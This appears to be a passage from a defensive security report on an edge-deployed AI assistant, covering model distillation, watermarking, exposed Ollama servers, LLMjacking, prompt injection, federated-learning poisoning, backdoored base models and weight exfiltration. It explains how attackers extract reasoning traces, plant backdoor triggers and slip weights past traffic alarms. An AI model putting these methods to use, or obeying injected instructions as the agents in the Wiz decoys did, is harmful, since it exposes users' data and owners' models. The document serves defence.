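| Identity checks | Each account costs more | Buys access from a reseller or uses stolen accounts | Slower sign-up, and exclusion of people who lack documents |
| Usage patterns | Campaigns end earlier | Spreads requests over more accounts | Less privacy, and some wrongful blocks |
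| Limits on outputs | Each answer teaches less | Trains on the final answers | Less control over answers and less insight into mistakes |
| Altered answers | The training data get worse | Checks answers against other sources | Worse answers, without warning, for anyone wrongly flagged |

Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate in April that all such measures involve a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to use. Anthropic has tightened identity checks for education, security research and start-up accounts, which fraudsters had exploited most. A mobile operator has an advantage because it already knows its subscribers and could confirm to the assistant's owner that a request comes from a genuine phone contract. This would not stop a company that buys contracts in bulk, as the accused companies did with premium AI subscriptions.

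The agencies' warning signs mostly concern usage. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists round-the-clock activity without human pauses, new subscriptions that reach their maximum almost at once, and groups of accounts that act together. Some honest business customers automate their work and produce the same signs, so the owner should treat them as reasons to look more closely.

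The strongest published results are for protecting hidden reasoning. OpenAI tested its defences with automated attackers that changed tactics when they failed. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. For reasoning in the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

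OpenAI trained the newer model to refuse such requests and added software that looks for leaks. This software also checks what the model sends to outside tools (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). The interface ties hidden reasoning to the conversation that produced it, so if a customer edits an earlier message, the later reasoning disappears.

At a success rate of 0.2 percent, 16 million attempts would still yield 32,000 pieces of reasoning, compared with 8.6 million at the old rate, although so many attempts would probably attract attention first. The test also measured only how often attackers obtained the reasoning, not how well a student model would learn without it. Jiang's result suggests that hiding reasoning does little to protect coding skills, which were the target of MiniMax, the source of most of the exchanges in Anthropic's February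 report.

Anthropic reported similar progress in October. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new measures cut the amount of data copiers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic based this estimate on its own traffic and acknowledges that it has not yet faced a highly sophisticated, persistent attempt to get round all the measures together. The estimate would also exclude any copiers Anthropic has not detected.

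Anthropic says its detection system wrongly flags fewer than 0.1 percent of cases. At an error rate of exactly 0.1 percent per request, the example assistant would wrongly block 110,000 of its 110 million daily requests, and a typical user would be wrongly blocked about once every 45 days. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests, so a customer can pay for a request that was blocked by mistake.

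Hiding the assistant's reasoning affects every user. O'Shei argues that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to trace what an AI agent did, because the reasoning often shows the first sign that an agent has gone wrong. The assistant's owner could show summaries to ordinary users and the full reasoning to verified business customers who run agents, though that again depends on identity checks.

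### The trouble with altered answers

The agencies also recommend that providers quietly change their answers to suspected copiers. Help Net Security lists several methods, such as varying the style, reaching a correct answer by a different route, reasoning less deeply, or passing the request to a weaker model without telling the customer.

The evidence that this works is mixed. Jiang tested paraphrased and deliberately poisoned answers and found that they barely harmed the student models. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, propose rewriting the teacher's reasoning so that a student learns less from it while the teacher performs as well as before. Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, consider how easily a copier could detect such changes. A copier who notices them can discard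 the spoiled answers or open new accounts. According to the agencies, the accused companies already use quality checks to look for countermeasures.

A wrongly flagged user has no such checks. Suppose 24,000 of the assistant's 5 million accounts belong to copiers, and a detector catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of the rest. It flags 21,600 copiers and about 5,000 honest users, so nearly one flagged account in five is honest. Those 5,000 people would receive worse answers, perhaps about their health or money, and would not know to complain.

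Safety researchers are at particular risk of being mistaken for copiers because they also send thousands of systematic questions. The agencies advise providers to inform researchers and outside evaluators about changes to the model, but this helps only if the provider knows who they are. For a consumer assistant, openly blocking a user and allowing an appeal is safer than secretly changing the answers. Changing the style of the answers is tolerable if the content remains correct, but deliberately adding errors is not.

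### Marks in models already on devices

When prevention fails, the owner may still want to prove that somebody else's model is a copy. The evidence can be a watermark, which the owner deliberately puts into the model, or a fingerprint, which here means a trait the model already has, such as its particular mistakes.

*THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that app stores could use to watermark models in finished Android apps. The models are image classifiers in a format that does not allow changes or further training, so the tool first rebuilds each model in an editable form. It then adds a secret trigger, such as a small square in one corner, to a set of images and picks a wrong label for the model to give them. Because the last layer is linear, the tool can calculate the weights that produce this label instead of training the model. To check a suspect app, the store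 gives it pictures with the trigger and counts how often it returns the secret label.

The tool marked 327 of 403 apps from Google Play (81.14 percent). In laboratory tests on three types of model, marked models gave the secret response over 80 percent of the time. Suppose a store tests a ten-label model with 50 trigger pictures, and 40 answers match the secret label. If an unmarked model gave that label one time in ten, the chance of 40 or more matches would be below one in 10³⁰.

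Such a number is not evidence of copying if the owner chose the pictures afterwards, because anyone can search for 50 unusual pictures on which a rival's model makes the mistakes they want. The owner should therefore deposit an encrypted, dated copy of the triggers and expected answers with a neutral party before releasing their own model.

Marks can also fail technically. A thief who learns the trigger can make the app reject pictures that contain it. The tool shows that an outsider can make a read-only model editable again, so a thief can change the weights too. THEMIS relies on an earlier finding that adding a second watermark does not erase the first, but a thief may also retrain or compress the model. Language models need different triggers, such as unusual phrases, and the tests did not cover them.

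A mark that is the same in every copy can identify the model's owner but not who leaked it. Telling 5 million phones apart takes 23 bits, which the owner could hide in each phone's adapters while keeping the large model file identical. With adapters for fifty matrices at 16 bits per weight, each phone would need its own 6.6 MB download, or 33 TB across all the phones. The marks would also have to survive two thieves comparing their adapters to find and blur the differences.

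### Checking which model a device runs

*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses watermarks to let a device maker restrict its phones to approved language models, so that a reseller cannot replace the preinstalled model. The maker adjusts the weights slightly so that multiplying each layer's output by a secret matrix gives a hidden code. While the model runs on the ordinary processor, a protected program regularly copies a few randomly chosen layers into the trusted execution environment (TEE) and checks their codes. If a code is wrong, the device stops the model.

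All the marked models in the test, with 1 to 15 billion weights, passed this check, and no unmarked model did. The marks barely changed the quality of the text, and the checks made each token take 8 to 9 percent longer on average. If an attacker replaces t of a model's M layers and the program checks k layers each time, the chance of escaping r checks is

(C(M − t, k) ÷ C(M, k))^r,

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k layers out of M. With 4 of 36 layers replaced and 4 checked, one check misses the change 61 percent of the time, but ten checks all miss it only 0.7 percent of the time.

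This protects the device but does not find copies elsewhere, because a thief who moves the weights to another computer leaves the checking program behind. The design also relies on a secure operating system, but the assistant's owner has to expect that some phone owners have taken control of theirs.

The code might still help to identify a stolen file if a court let the owner examine it. When Zhang and colleagues retrained all layers of a marked Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, 84.84 percent of the code's bits remained correct, compared with 67.71 percent in the unmarked original. None of the layers passed the all-or-nothing check, which is what a device maker wants. A court would need a looser test and evidence of how often unrelated models reach a similar score. Half the bits is the wrong baseline for chance agreement, since the unmarked model already matched about two thirds of them.

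### Marks that pass through the answers

Watermarks in a model's weights rarely help against copying through queries. The attacker trains a student model on the original model's answers to ordinary prompts, and unless those prompts happen to contain the secret trigger, the marked behaviour doesn't appear in the training data, so the owner has to put the mark into the answers.

Ma and colleagues propose embedding a verifiable watermark in the rewritten reasoning, in addition to making it less useful for training. The general idea behind such marks is statistical. Suppose the assistant often has to choose between two equally good phrasings. An unmarked model picks the first half of the time, while the marked assistant follows a secret rule and picks the favoured phrasing 60 percent of the time. A student trained on many of its answers may pick up the habit. To show that a suspect's rate differs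 from 50 percent by five standard deviations, the owner needs about

n = (5 × 0.5 ÷ d)²

choices, where d is the difference in rates. If the student copies the habit fully, d is 0.10 and 625 choices are enough. If only a tenth of its training examples came from the assistant and the habit weakens in proportion, d is 0.01 and the owner needs 62,500. Mixing in other data is therefore an effective way to hide, because a habit ten times weaker takes a hundred times as many choices to detect.

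A copier can also paraphrase the answers before training on them. Jiang found that paraphrasing by the provider barely hurts a student model, so a copier could probably paraphrase without much harm to its own student. If a provider marks its reasoning but hides it, the mark cannot reach a student that sees only the answers, so the provider has to mark the answers or the summaries as well.

### What a mark would prove in a dispute

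| Evidence | What it would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger answers, deposited in advance | The suspect model contains the owner's marked weights, or changed versions of them | Who copied the file, and whether they had a licence |
| Hidden code in the weights | The same, if a court orders access to the file | How often unrelated models come close |
| Mark in the answers | The suspect learned from text that the assistant wrote | Who collected the text, and under what terms |
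| Shared mistakes | The two models have a common source | Whether that source is the public base model |
| Account and payment records | Who asked the questions | Whether the answers went into training |

The third row matters most for imitation by queries. A company that never used the assistant could still pick up the mark by training on web pages where people have posted the assistant's answers. A suspect without the mark may still have copied the assistant and paraphrased its answers.

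An owner who uses shared mistakes as evidence of copying has to exclude those that come from the public base model. Suppose the owner's assistant answers 200 of 1,000 test questions wrongly, and the base model gives the same wrong answer to 120 of them. Only the other 80 can be evidence of copying. If a suspect model repeats 60 of these while independently fine-tuned versions of the same base model repeat about 10, copying is a good explanation. If the independent versions repeat 50, the mistakes probably come from the task.

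The accusations of 2026 rest mainly on account evidence. Anthropic cited IP addresses, request data, infrastructure and reports from other companies that had noticed the same actors. The owner of the example assistant should keep comparable records for suspected accounts, because a mark in a rival's model is much more convincing when payment records show that the rival sent the questions. Keeping these records only for suspected accounts also limits the loss of privacy, provided the owner deletes the rest of the pool on schedule.

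## Securing the serving software and preventing misuse

Account limits and identity checks work only if every request passes through them. On an edge server, the serving software receives requests and runs the model. Anyone who can reach this software directly bypasses the checks, and a flaw in it can expose the model's weights to outsiders without any attack on the model itself.

### What the serving software does

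Serving software such as Ollama, vLLM or NVIDIA's Triton loads the model's weights into the accelerator's memory, groups waiting requests so that the accelerator can process several at once, and sends the answers back over the network. Many operators put a gateway program in front of it to check the caller's key and forward the request to the right model.

The serving software often accepts management commands too. As Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ollama in the Wild*, Ollama lets callers download, create, copy and delete models through the same interface that answers questions. It can also upload a model to another server. These functions are convenient on a developer's own laptop, but a stranger can also use them on a server that doesn't check who is calling.

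A TEE does not solve this problem, because the approved program inside it holds the decrypted weights and can leak them through an open management interface or a programming error. The owner of the example assistant should therefore remove the management functions from the version it approves. The attestation fingerprint should also cover the program's settings, or the site operator could reopen an interface without changing the program.

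### Servers open to the internet

Ollama has no built-in login. A standard installation accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but the usual command for running the official container, a ready-packaged copy of the software, opens it to every network the machine is connected to. Many tutorials also tell users to open Ollama this way for remote access.

Xu and colleagues searched the IPv4 internet for open Ollama servers every day for a year. They found 10,473 on 14 February 2025 and 16,059 on 13 February 2026. Other counts vary widely. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the scanning company Censys, reports 175,108 servers. Censys' *Ollama Drama* reports about 10,600, and Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) about 300,000.

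| Count | What it covers | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Addresses that answered on one day, 13 February 2026 | 16,059 |
| Xu and colleagues | All addresses that answered at least once in the year before | 152,137 |
| SentinelLABS | All hosts seen in 293 days | 175,108 |
| Censys | Around September 2025, without likely decoys | About 10,600 |
| Cyera | May 2026, with no method given in the advisory | About 300,000 |

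The two largest counts with a known method add up servers that were never all online at the same time. In the study by Xu and colleagues, half of the addresses answered on five days or fewer, and a cloud server that changes its address counts twice. Some of the rest are decoys that researchers set up to watch attackers. Censys left out machines that offered more than 45 services, because hardly any real server offers that many. The most credible estimate is between 10,000 and 16,000 open servers on a given day.

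Few of these are likely to be mobile operators' edge servers, and a server behind an operator's firewall would not show up in such a scan. The same mistake would still expose it to other tenants at the site, or to any phone that can reach its address through the mobile network. The assistant's owner should test its servers from those positions as well as from the internet.

### Flaws that outlive their repair

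In May 2026, Cyera disclosed a flaw in Ollama that it named Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482). A malformed model file could make Ollama read past the end of the data it had received, letting an attacker retrieve the adjacent memory without logging in. Cyera lists users' messages, system prompts and access keys among the data that could leak, but not model weights.

If the example assistant's serving software still had the shared model key in memory, a leak of those 16 bytes would amount to theft of the 1.5 GB model. A small separate program should unlock the weights and erase the key before the serving software accepts its first request.

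The fix makes Ollama check the size a file declares against the data it contains. It came out on 25 February in version 0.17.1 (NewMaxx, 2026, *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE*). Owners who updated monthly therefore had it before the public announcement ten weeks later.

Most owners of open servers don't update them. Xu and colleagues tracked five patched flaws and found that only 0.43 to 2.90 percent of the affected addresses later ran a patched version. One of the flaws, Probllama, lets an attacker run programs on the server and so copy any model stored there. Ollama fixed it in 2024 with version 0.1.34. In February 2026, 9.27 percent of the servers that reported a version still ran an older one, up from 7.88 percent a year earlier. The most common version over that year was 0.1.33.

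This neglect is hard to see in overall figures. Two months after Ollama fixed a fault in its access control, the share of servers running the old software had fallen from 60.98 to 41.04 percent, mostly because old servers disappeared and new ones started with newer software. An owner of many edge sites should therefore record the version at each site rather than rely on an average.

Gateways need the same care because they store the keys to every model behind them. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes a flaw in LiteLLM, a common gateway, that gave callers full access to its tool connections even when their credentials had failed the check. Another flaw let attackers run their own commands, and in June 2026 the US agency CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers are using. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports attacks on a critical LiteLLM flaw within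 five days of its announcement.

### The market for stolen access

Criminals sell access to other people's models, a practice known as LLMjacking. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes one such operation. Automated scanners searched for open servers, and two to eight hours later a second group of machines tested the servers they found. A marketplace then offered access to more than 30 model providers at discounts of 40 to 60 percent. Decoys belonging to the security company Pillar recorded 35,000 attack sessions, about 972 a day. These included sessions from a separate campaign that was looking for servers that connect models to files and databases, which accounted for 60 percent of the traffic by late January.

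Stolen keys cost their owners more than open servers do, because they give access to expensive cloud models. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that Google's threat researchers saw one thief make more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, costing the victim nearly $1 million. The thief was supplying a service that sold unlimited use for about $60 a month. A spending limit would have greatly reduced the loss. If the assistant's owner normally spends $5,000 a day on its cloud model and stops all calls at $15,000, a thief spending at that rate would reach the limit in about seven minutes. The limit would also cut off honest users, so phones need to be able to switch to their own model.

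Some thieves use the stolen computing time to attack others. Between March and May 2026, three operators used Zenity Labs' decoy servers to run hacking tools, two of which were designed to find and exploit weaknesses without human help. An owner whose server is used in such an attack may have to explain it to the victim.

Authentication does not stop people who misuse genuine accounts. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, examined 513 open-source projects that turn free access to chat websites and apps into a general interface for other software. Developers started 93 percent of these projects in 2026. Of their 1,588 routes to a model, 83.2 percent imitate the messages that the genuine website or app sends, and 19.1 percent can choose or switch between several accounts. Of the 62 services whose terms the researchers could check, 58 prohibit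 at least one of these practices.

The assistant's owner could require each request to carry a signature from a phone that has passed attestation, which a program on a rented server could not produce. But the edge servers exist partly to serve older phones, many of which cannot pass attestation. For those phones, the owner can use the mobile operator's subscriber check instead and set a lower daily usage limit.

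### Instructions hidden in what the model reads

A language model receives its owner's instructions, the user's request and any documents as one sequence of tokens. Training teaches it to treat these parts differently but doesn't guarantee that it will. If the model summarises a message that contains a command, it may carry out the command. This is called prompt injection, and the damage depends mostly on what the model can do. A model that only writes text can mislead its user, while one that can open files or send messages can pass private data to a stranger.

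Over 90 days, Wiz watched attackers target AI agents on its decoy servers. They sent prompts intended to make an agent run a command that contacted a computer they controlled, so they would know if the attempt had worked. When an attempt worked, they installed cryptocurrency-mining software. Wiz inferred the prompts from the commands the agents ran and gives no success rate. The attackers had direct access to these agents, unlike someone who can only send the user a message.

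According to SentinelLABS, 48 percent of the open Ollama servers it found ran models that can call tools, and 22 percent could process images, in which an attacker can also hide instructions. These figures cover what the models support and don't measure how many owners had connected a tool. If an open server has access to a company's documents, an attacker can get their contents by asking the model for them.

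Filters that look for suspicious instructions catch known wording, but the attackers in the Wiz study encoded their commands to get past simple filters. Even a good filter lets many attacks through when they are easy to repeat. If somebody sends a hostile message to all 5 million users of the assistant and the filter stops 99 percent, 50,000 copies still reach the model.

Restricting what the assistant can do works better because it does not depend on recognising the attack. After the assistant has read a message from a stranger, the software around it could block it from sending anything or opening other files until the user starts a new task. The software can ask the user before allowing the remaining actions, but users who see such questions many times a day tend to agree without reading them, so the owner should keep them for actions that cannot be undone, such as payments.

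### Requests that use up an edge server

A model's work grows with the number of tokens it reads and writes, so even a short request can take a lot of computation if it triggers a long output. Attackers can exploit this to slow down a service and increase its energy use. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide by Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu of the Japan AI Safety Institute, lists these energy-latency attacks among eleven types of attack on AI. A cloud service can add machines and pass on the cost, but an edge server has a fixed number of processors, so honest users have to wait.

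Suppose a site can write 10,000 tokens a second in total and a normal reply has 200 tokens. The site can then complete 50 replies a second. An attacker who asks for 4,000-token stories needs only

10,000 ÷ 4,000 = 2.5 requests per second

to occupy the whole site. Spread over 100 accounts, that is one request from each account every 40 seconds, which looks harmless to a system that counts requests. The thief who made 500,000 calls in eight hours sent at least 17 a second, so replies of less than 600 tokens would have been enough to fill this site.

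The owner should count tokens instead of requests. It can cap the length of each prompt and reply and share the processors equally among the waiting accounts, so that an account with ten long requests gets no more time than one with a single short request. Equal sharing does little to stop an attacker with thousands of accounts, and a cap on length annoys people who need long documents. When the site is full, newer phones can run the request themselves, but older ones have to wait or use a more distant site.

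### Poisoned updates from phones

The owner could improve its adapters with federated learning. Each phone trains the adapter on its user's data and sends only the weight changes to a server, which averages the changes from many phones. The data stay on the phones, but the server has to accept weight changes from devices it does not control. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, define poisoning as adding malicious samples to training to cause a particular kind of misbehaviour. In federated learning, an attacker can cause such misbehaviour by training on false data or by altering the weight changes directly.

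Take a single weight and 1,000 phones. If 999 honest phones each propose a change of +0.01 and a hostile one sends −500, the average is

(999 × 0.01 − 500) ÷ 1,000 ≈ −0.49.

One phone's change has outweighed all the others. If the server limits each phone's change to between −0.02 and +0.02, the average is 0.00997, close to the change the honest phones sent.

A limit on update size does not stop an attacker who controls enough phones for enough rounds. If 300 of 1,000 phones are hostile and each sends −0.02, the average drops to 0.001 and the adapter hardly improves. A backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a rare phrase appears, needs far fewer hostile phones because honest phones may barely change the weights involved. If ten of the 1,000 phones push such a weight by 0.02 in every round and the others do not counteract them, it moves by 0.1 in 500 rounds.

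Privacy measures make poisoning harder to detect. Many designs use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server recover only the sum of the phones' updates, so it cannot examine any single one. A phone's TEE could apply the limit before encrypting the update and prove by attestation that it did so, but it cannot detect whether the user typed false text on purpose. Poisoning can also make it easier to find out whether a given person's data were used in training, as Wang and Luan note, which undermines the reason for keeping the data on phones.

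The owner should accept updates only from attested phones, test each new adapter on fixed questions before release, and keep the previous one ready to restore. If an assistant's adapters improve well enough on the owner's own examples, it is simpler to leave out federated learning.

### Backdoored models from repositories

The assistant began as a public base model that its owner downloaded from a repository. Such a file can be dangerous in two ways.

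Some file formats can contain program code that runs when the software loads the model. Kiribuchi and colleagues call this code injection and note that the NIST catalogue of attacks on machine learning, which many companies use as a checklist, omits it. Formats that store only weights remove this danger, but a smaller one remains because the software that reads them may have faults. Bleeding Llama, for example, involved GGUF, a format for storing weights.

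The weights may also contain a backdoor. Even a very small change can matter. Researchers changed a prediction model on a virtual iPhone by editing 16 bytes. Ordinary testing rarely finds a backdoor because the model behaves well until it receives the trigger. A trigger of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 could be any of 10¹⁵ sequences, and testing all of them at a million per second would take about 32 years.

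The owner can download the base model from its original publisher, check the publisher's signature and record the file's fingerprint, so that every later build uses the same file. This stops someone from replacing the model in transit. The signature would still be valid if the publisher were dishonest or someone had poisoned its training data. Fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor planted this way, since the owner's examples are unlikely to contain the trigger. The limits on what the assistant may do after reading a stranger's text also help against backdoors, because the trigger has to arrive in some text.

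### Why a traffic limit protects a small model less

A thief inside a server has to send the model out. If the site pads its answers to 2,560 bytes a second per conversation, 500 simultaneous conversations produce 1.28 million bytes a second. If an alarm goes off only when outgoing traffic rises more than 5 percent above that level, the thief can send up to 64,000 bytes a second unnoticed.

| What the thief sends | Size | Time below the alarm |
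|---|---|---|
| Adapters for fifty matrices | 6.6 MB | Under 2 minutes |
| The example assistant | 1.5 GB | 6.5 hours |
| A cloud model with a trillion weights at 8 bits | 1,000 GB | About 6 months |

The owner may replace the cloud model before an attacker finishes stealing it, but has only one night to detect theft of the small model and too little time to detect theft of the adapters. Tightening the alarm threshold to 1 percent would extend the time for the small model to about 33 hours, but ordinary variation in traffic would constantly set off the alarm.

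For the edge server, restricting where traffic can go is more useful than limiting its volume. The serving software needs to reach only the gateway, the key server, the update server and the log store. A firewall can block all other traffic, and if it runs outside the machine, an intruder who controls the machine cannot switch it off. The firewall also stops management commands from sending a model to an unknown server.

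An intruder who controls the serving software could still steal the model by putting pieces of it into replies to their own accounts. At 2,560 bytes a second, copying out the 1.5 GB would take 6.8 days through one conversation, or about 1.6 hours through 100 at once. Padding makes this easier because it gives every answer spare room, and the gateway cannot inspect answers that the TEE has encrypted for the phone. The owner therefore has to choose between hiding conversations from observers and watching for this kind of theft. Limiting the total length of answers per account slows the thief and has little effect on ordinary users.

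### The operating routine

Ordinary measures prevent most of these attacks. The table lists them for the assistant, along with the point at which each stops helping.

| Measure | For the example assistant | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | List every server, model copy, gateway and key, with a named person responsible | Misses whatever staff set up without telling anyone |
| Authentication | Check the caller on every interface, including management and test systems | Does not stop stolen keys |
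| Least privilege | Give each key one model, one site and a short life | More keys to renew, and an outage if renewal fails |
| Signed models | Load only files and adapters that the owner has signed | Does not show that a signed model is harmless |
| Patch deadlines | Update every site within days, and shut out those that miss the date | Does not cover flaws nobody has repaired |
| Logs | Record callers, token counts, management commands and outgoing connections, and store them elsewhere | Without the text of prompts, some misuse stays hidden |
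| Outgoing traffic | Allow only the four destinations the server needs | Answers can still carry data out |

Authentication must also cover connections between machines at the same site, because an intruder or a hostile tenant may already be inside. Zero-trust designs for 6G networks apply the same rule across the whole network. In IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*, Dan Moore of the identity company FusionAuth recommends short-lived credentials that give access only to the model the holder needs. A stolen key that expires after an hour has little resale value unless the thief can renew it.

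Patching is the hardest measure to carry out at unattended sites, which nobody may visit for weeks. Monthly updates were fast enough for Bleeding Llama but not for the LiteLLM flaw, which attackers exploited within five days. Wiz warns that attackers study fixes to open-source software as soon as they appear in the code, often before the flaw has a number in the public catalogue. The owner should update one site first, watch it for a few hours and then update the others remotely.

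The key server can enforce the deadline. Once the owner removes the old version from the approved list, a site that has missed the update loses access to the model at its next daily renewal, and its requests go to another site. This causes a short delay for some users.

Operators should set alarms for system changes as well as request volume. In several break-ins that Google's Mandiant team investigated, the victim had switched off its AI services and the intruders switched them on. Other thieves tested stolen keys with requests too small to set off an alarm, Help Net Security reports. A new administrator account, a newly enabled model or serving software starting a command shell would each be a better warning than an hour of heavy traffic. Wiz recommends monitoring for shells started by serving software because they reveal a break-in whichever flaw the attacker used.

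### After a suspected theft

The owner should decide on these steps in advance, since it may have only hours to act.

1. Disconnect the server from the network without switching it off, because its memory may contain evidence, and send its users to another site.
2. Stop renewing its keys and replace every password, access key and certificate that the server could read. Cyera advises assuming that an open server has lost all of them.
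3. Compare the outgoing traffic with the size of the model and the adapters to judge what could have left.
4. Search the other systems that those keys opened. Mandiant found that intruders had created hidden accounts, one of them posing as a billing tool.
5. Rebuild the server from signed software, and encrypt the next version of the model with a new key.
6. Tell the mobile operator and the cloud company, and tell users if somebody may have read their messages.

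The third step may be inconclusive. If a server normally sends 110 GB a day, the theft of 1.5 GB can go unnoticed in its daily totals. If the records cannot rule out theft, the owner should assume that the weights were stolen and use the triggers it deposited before release to look for copies.

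## Judging the security architectures proposed for whole networks

Researchers and standards groups have also proposed security architectures for entire mobile networks that rely heavily on AI models. Most are meant for 6G, the generation of mobile networks expected around 2030. The assistant's owner will come across them when a mobile operator offers to host the model and cites one as proof that its network is secure.

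### Why the designs span several layers

A signature on a message proves who sent it and that nobody altered it, but not that its content is true. If an attacker fools a base station's sensors with a forged radio signal, the base station signs the false reading as usual and other systems act on it. The network can do the wrong thing even when every layer's defence works as intended. Son, Chien and Kim (2025), in *Trustworthy GenAI over 6G*, therefore want engineers to design wireless security and AI security together, and they point out that earlier work mostly treated the two separately.

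AI agents strengthen the argument because they can change a network setting in response to a false reading before a person sees it. According to *Secure Agentic AI and Multimodal Intelligence in 6G Communication Systems* (2026), most surveys of AI in 6G treat it as a tool for prediction or optimisation and leave out agents that keep a memory, call other software and take several steps on their own.

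A design for a whole network is much harder to test than a defence for one layer. Researchers tend to test only one small part of the design, so a reader has to check which part the experiment covered.

### Sorting attacks by the kind of AI

*Spear or Shield* (Du, Niyato and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt at an overview, from the first year after ChatGPT's release. It distinguishes generative AI, which produces new data, from discriminative AI, which maps an input to a label or decision, and sorts attacks and defences by which kind carries them out.

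| | As attacker | As defender |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | Writes phishing messages; blends two faces into one picture to fool face recognition | Generates test attacks for classifiers; cleans altered images |
| Discriminative AI | Manipulates generative models through their prompts or training data | Filters harmful answers; measures bias |

The scheme is a useful reminder that attackers and defenders can use the same technology, but it is a poor basis for a threat model. Prompt injection is classified under discriminative AI, although a person can write a hostile instruction without any model. The scheme also omits what the attacker can access, which largely determines how dangerous an attack is, and its list of attacks does not include theft of a model's weights.

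In the paper's case study, a user asks a service provider for 50 images. The provider fetches them from a public server where attackers have planted altered ones, and each fetched image has a 30 percent chance of being altered. The user notices the altered images and requests replacements, which uses energy.

The defence uses a diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise step by step. Adding noise to an altered image and then removing it tends to erase the alteration, so the provider can check each image this way before sending it. Running more steps catches more attacks but uses more energy. Du and colleagues assumed that sending one image uses 4 watt-hours (Wh) and each step uses 0.05 Wh.

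| Steps per image | Images sent again | Total energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 332 Wh |
| 29 | 6 | 305.2 Wh |
| 48 | 2 | 358.4 Wh |

The abstract reports a drop from 32 repeated images to 6 and an energy saving of 8.7 percent, but the detailed figures give 33 repeated images rather than 32 and a saving of 8.1 percent of the undefended total. The last row contains another error, since 52 images at 48 steps would take 332.8 Wh, while the published 358.4 Wh fits 56 images.

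A bigger problem is that the undefended run was unlucky. It drew 27 altered images in the first 50, where 15 would be typical, and a batch that bad turns up about once in 3,000 tries. On average, the provider would need

50 ÷ 0.7 × 4 Wh ≈ 286 Wh

without any defence. Checking an image takes 29 × 0.05 = 1.45 Wh, so even a filter that never made a mistake would use 50 × (4 + 1.45) = 272.5 Wh, a saving of under 5 percent. If the filter misses 5 altered images in 27, as it seems to have done here, the average is about 289 Wh and the saving disappears.

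The result also depends on the assumption that sending an image takes 4 Wh, nearly 190 times the energy of all the transmissions in the 30-agent jamming simulation by Song and colleagues. If sending an image took less than about 3.4 Wh, even a perfect filter would use more energy than it saved.

The case study explored a trade-off between computing and transmission under assumed resource demands. It did not test attackers who know about the filter and design images to get past it, and it used no real radio link. Although Du and colleagues describe the attack as data poisoning, no model trains on the altered images, which go straight to the user.

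### From a forged signal to a wrong decision

Son and colleagues describe how a single disturbance could spread through a 6G network, using examples such as a swarm of drones:

1. An attacker forges or replays radio signals, and the drones misjudge their surroundings.
2. The drones train on the false data and send their updates to a federated learning server, which mixes the errors into a shared model.
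3. The false data also reach the digital twin, a virtual copy of the physical surroundings that the network keeps up to date from sensor readings. The twin no longer matches reality.
4. A telecom language model, trained on protocol documents and network logs, reads the twin's state as part of its input and makes a bad decision, which the network carries out.

Some of these errors can compound. If the network uses a diffusion model to generate extra training data, a corrupted diffusion model worsens the shared model, and the corrupted updates then worsen the diffusion model. Attackers could also build their own digital twin and telecom model to rehearse attacks.

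Each step is plausible, but Son and colleagues did not run the whole chain, so nobody knows how much of a disturbance would remain at the end.

A misled control model could misroute the example assistant's traffic or shut down a site. It could not read the assistant's weights as long as the TEE remains secure and the owner, not the operator, runs the key server.

### A defence that keeps changing

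Son and colleagues propose adaptive evolutionary defence, which repeatedly generates defences, attacks them in simulation and deploys the ones that best withstand the attacks.

The policy generator proposes defence settings by varying and recombining ones that worked before. It sometimes adds random changes so that the search doesn't settle on a defence against only one kind of attack. A telecom language model rules out settings that the network could not use. A digital twin driven by a diffusion model forecasts radio conditions and likely attacks, so that the search can start before an attack arrives.

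The fitness evaluator tests each candidate against simulated attacks, including jamming, poisoned data and interference with the reference signals that receivers use to measure a channel. It also checks that the simulated attacks are physically possible and requests a new simulation when its attack models seem out of date.

The coordinator introduces the best candidate defences in stages and monitors the network's performance. If performance nears a set minimum, or if the coordinator detects an attack it cannot classify, it returns to an older, proven defence. In the second case, the system studies the new attack while the old defence runs.

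The design rests on an unusual definition of security. Son and colleagues consider it impossible to prevent every attack, so they call a system secure if its performance stays above a floor whatever the attacker does:

P(a) ≥ T for every attack a,

where P(a) is performance under attack a and T is the lowest acceptable level. This suits a radio function, which should keep working under interference. But the definition covers every possible attack, while a simulation can only try some of them. The designer also chooses T, and a low enough floor makes almost any system secure.

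The performance floor doesn't measure secrecy. Suppose the assistant answers 80 percent of test questions correctly and the owner sets T at 75 percent. If a thief copies the 1.5 GB file, the score stays at 80 percent, so the system is still secure by this definition. An eavesdropper who records users' messages doesn't lower the score either. Searching only for better performance might even lead to settings that make theft easier, such as keeping copies of a model at more sites.

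### The Port-LLM experiment

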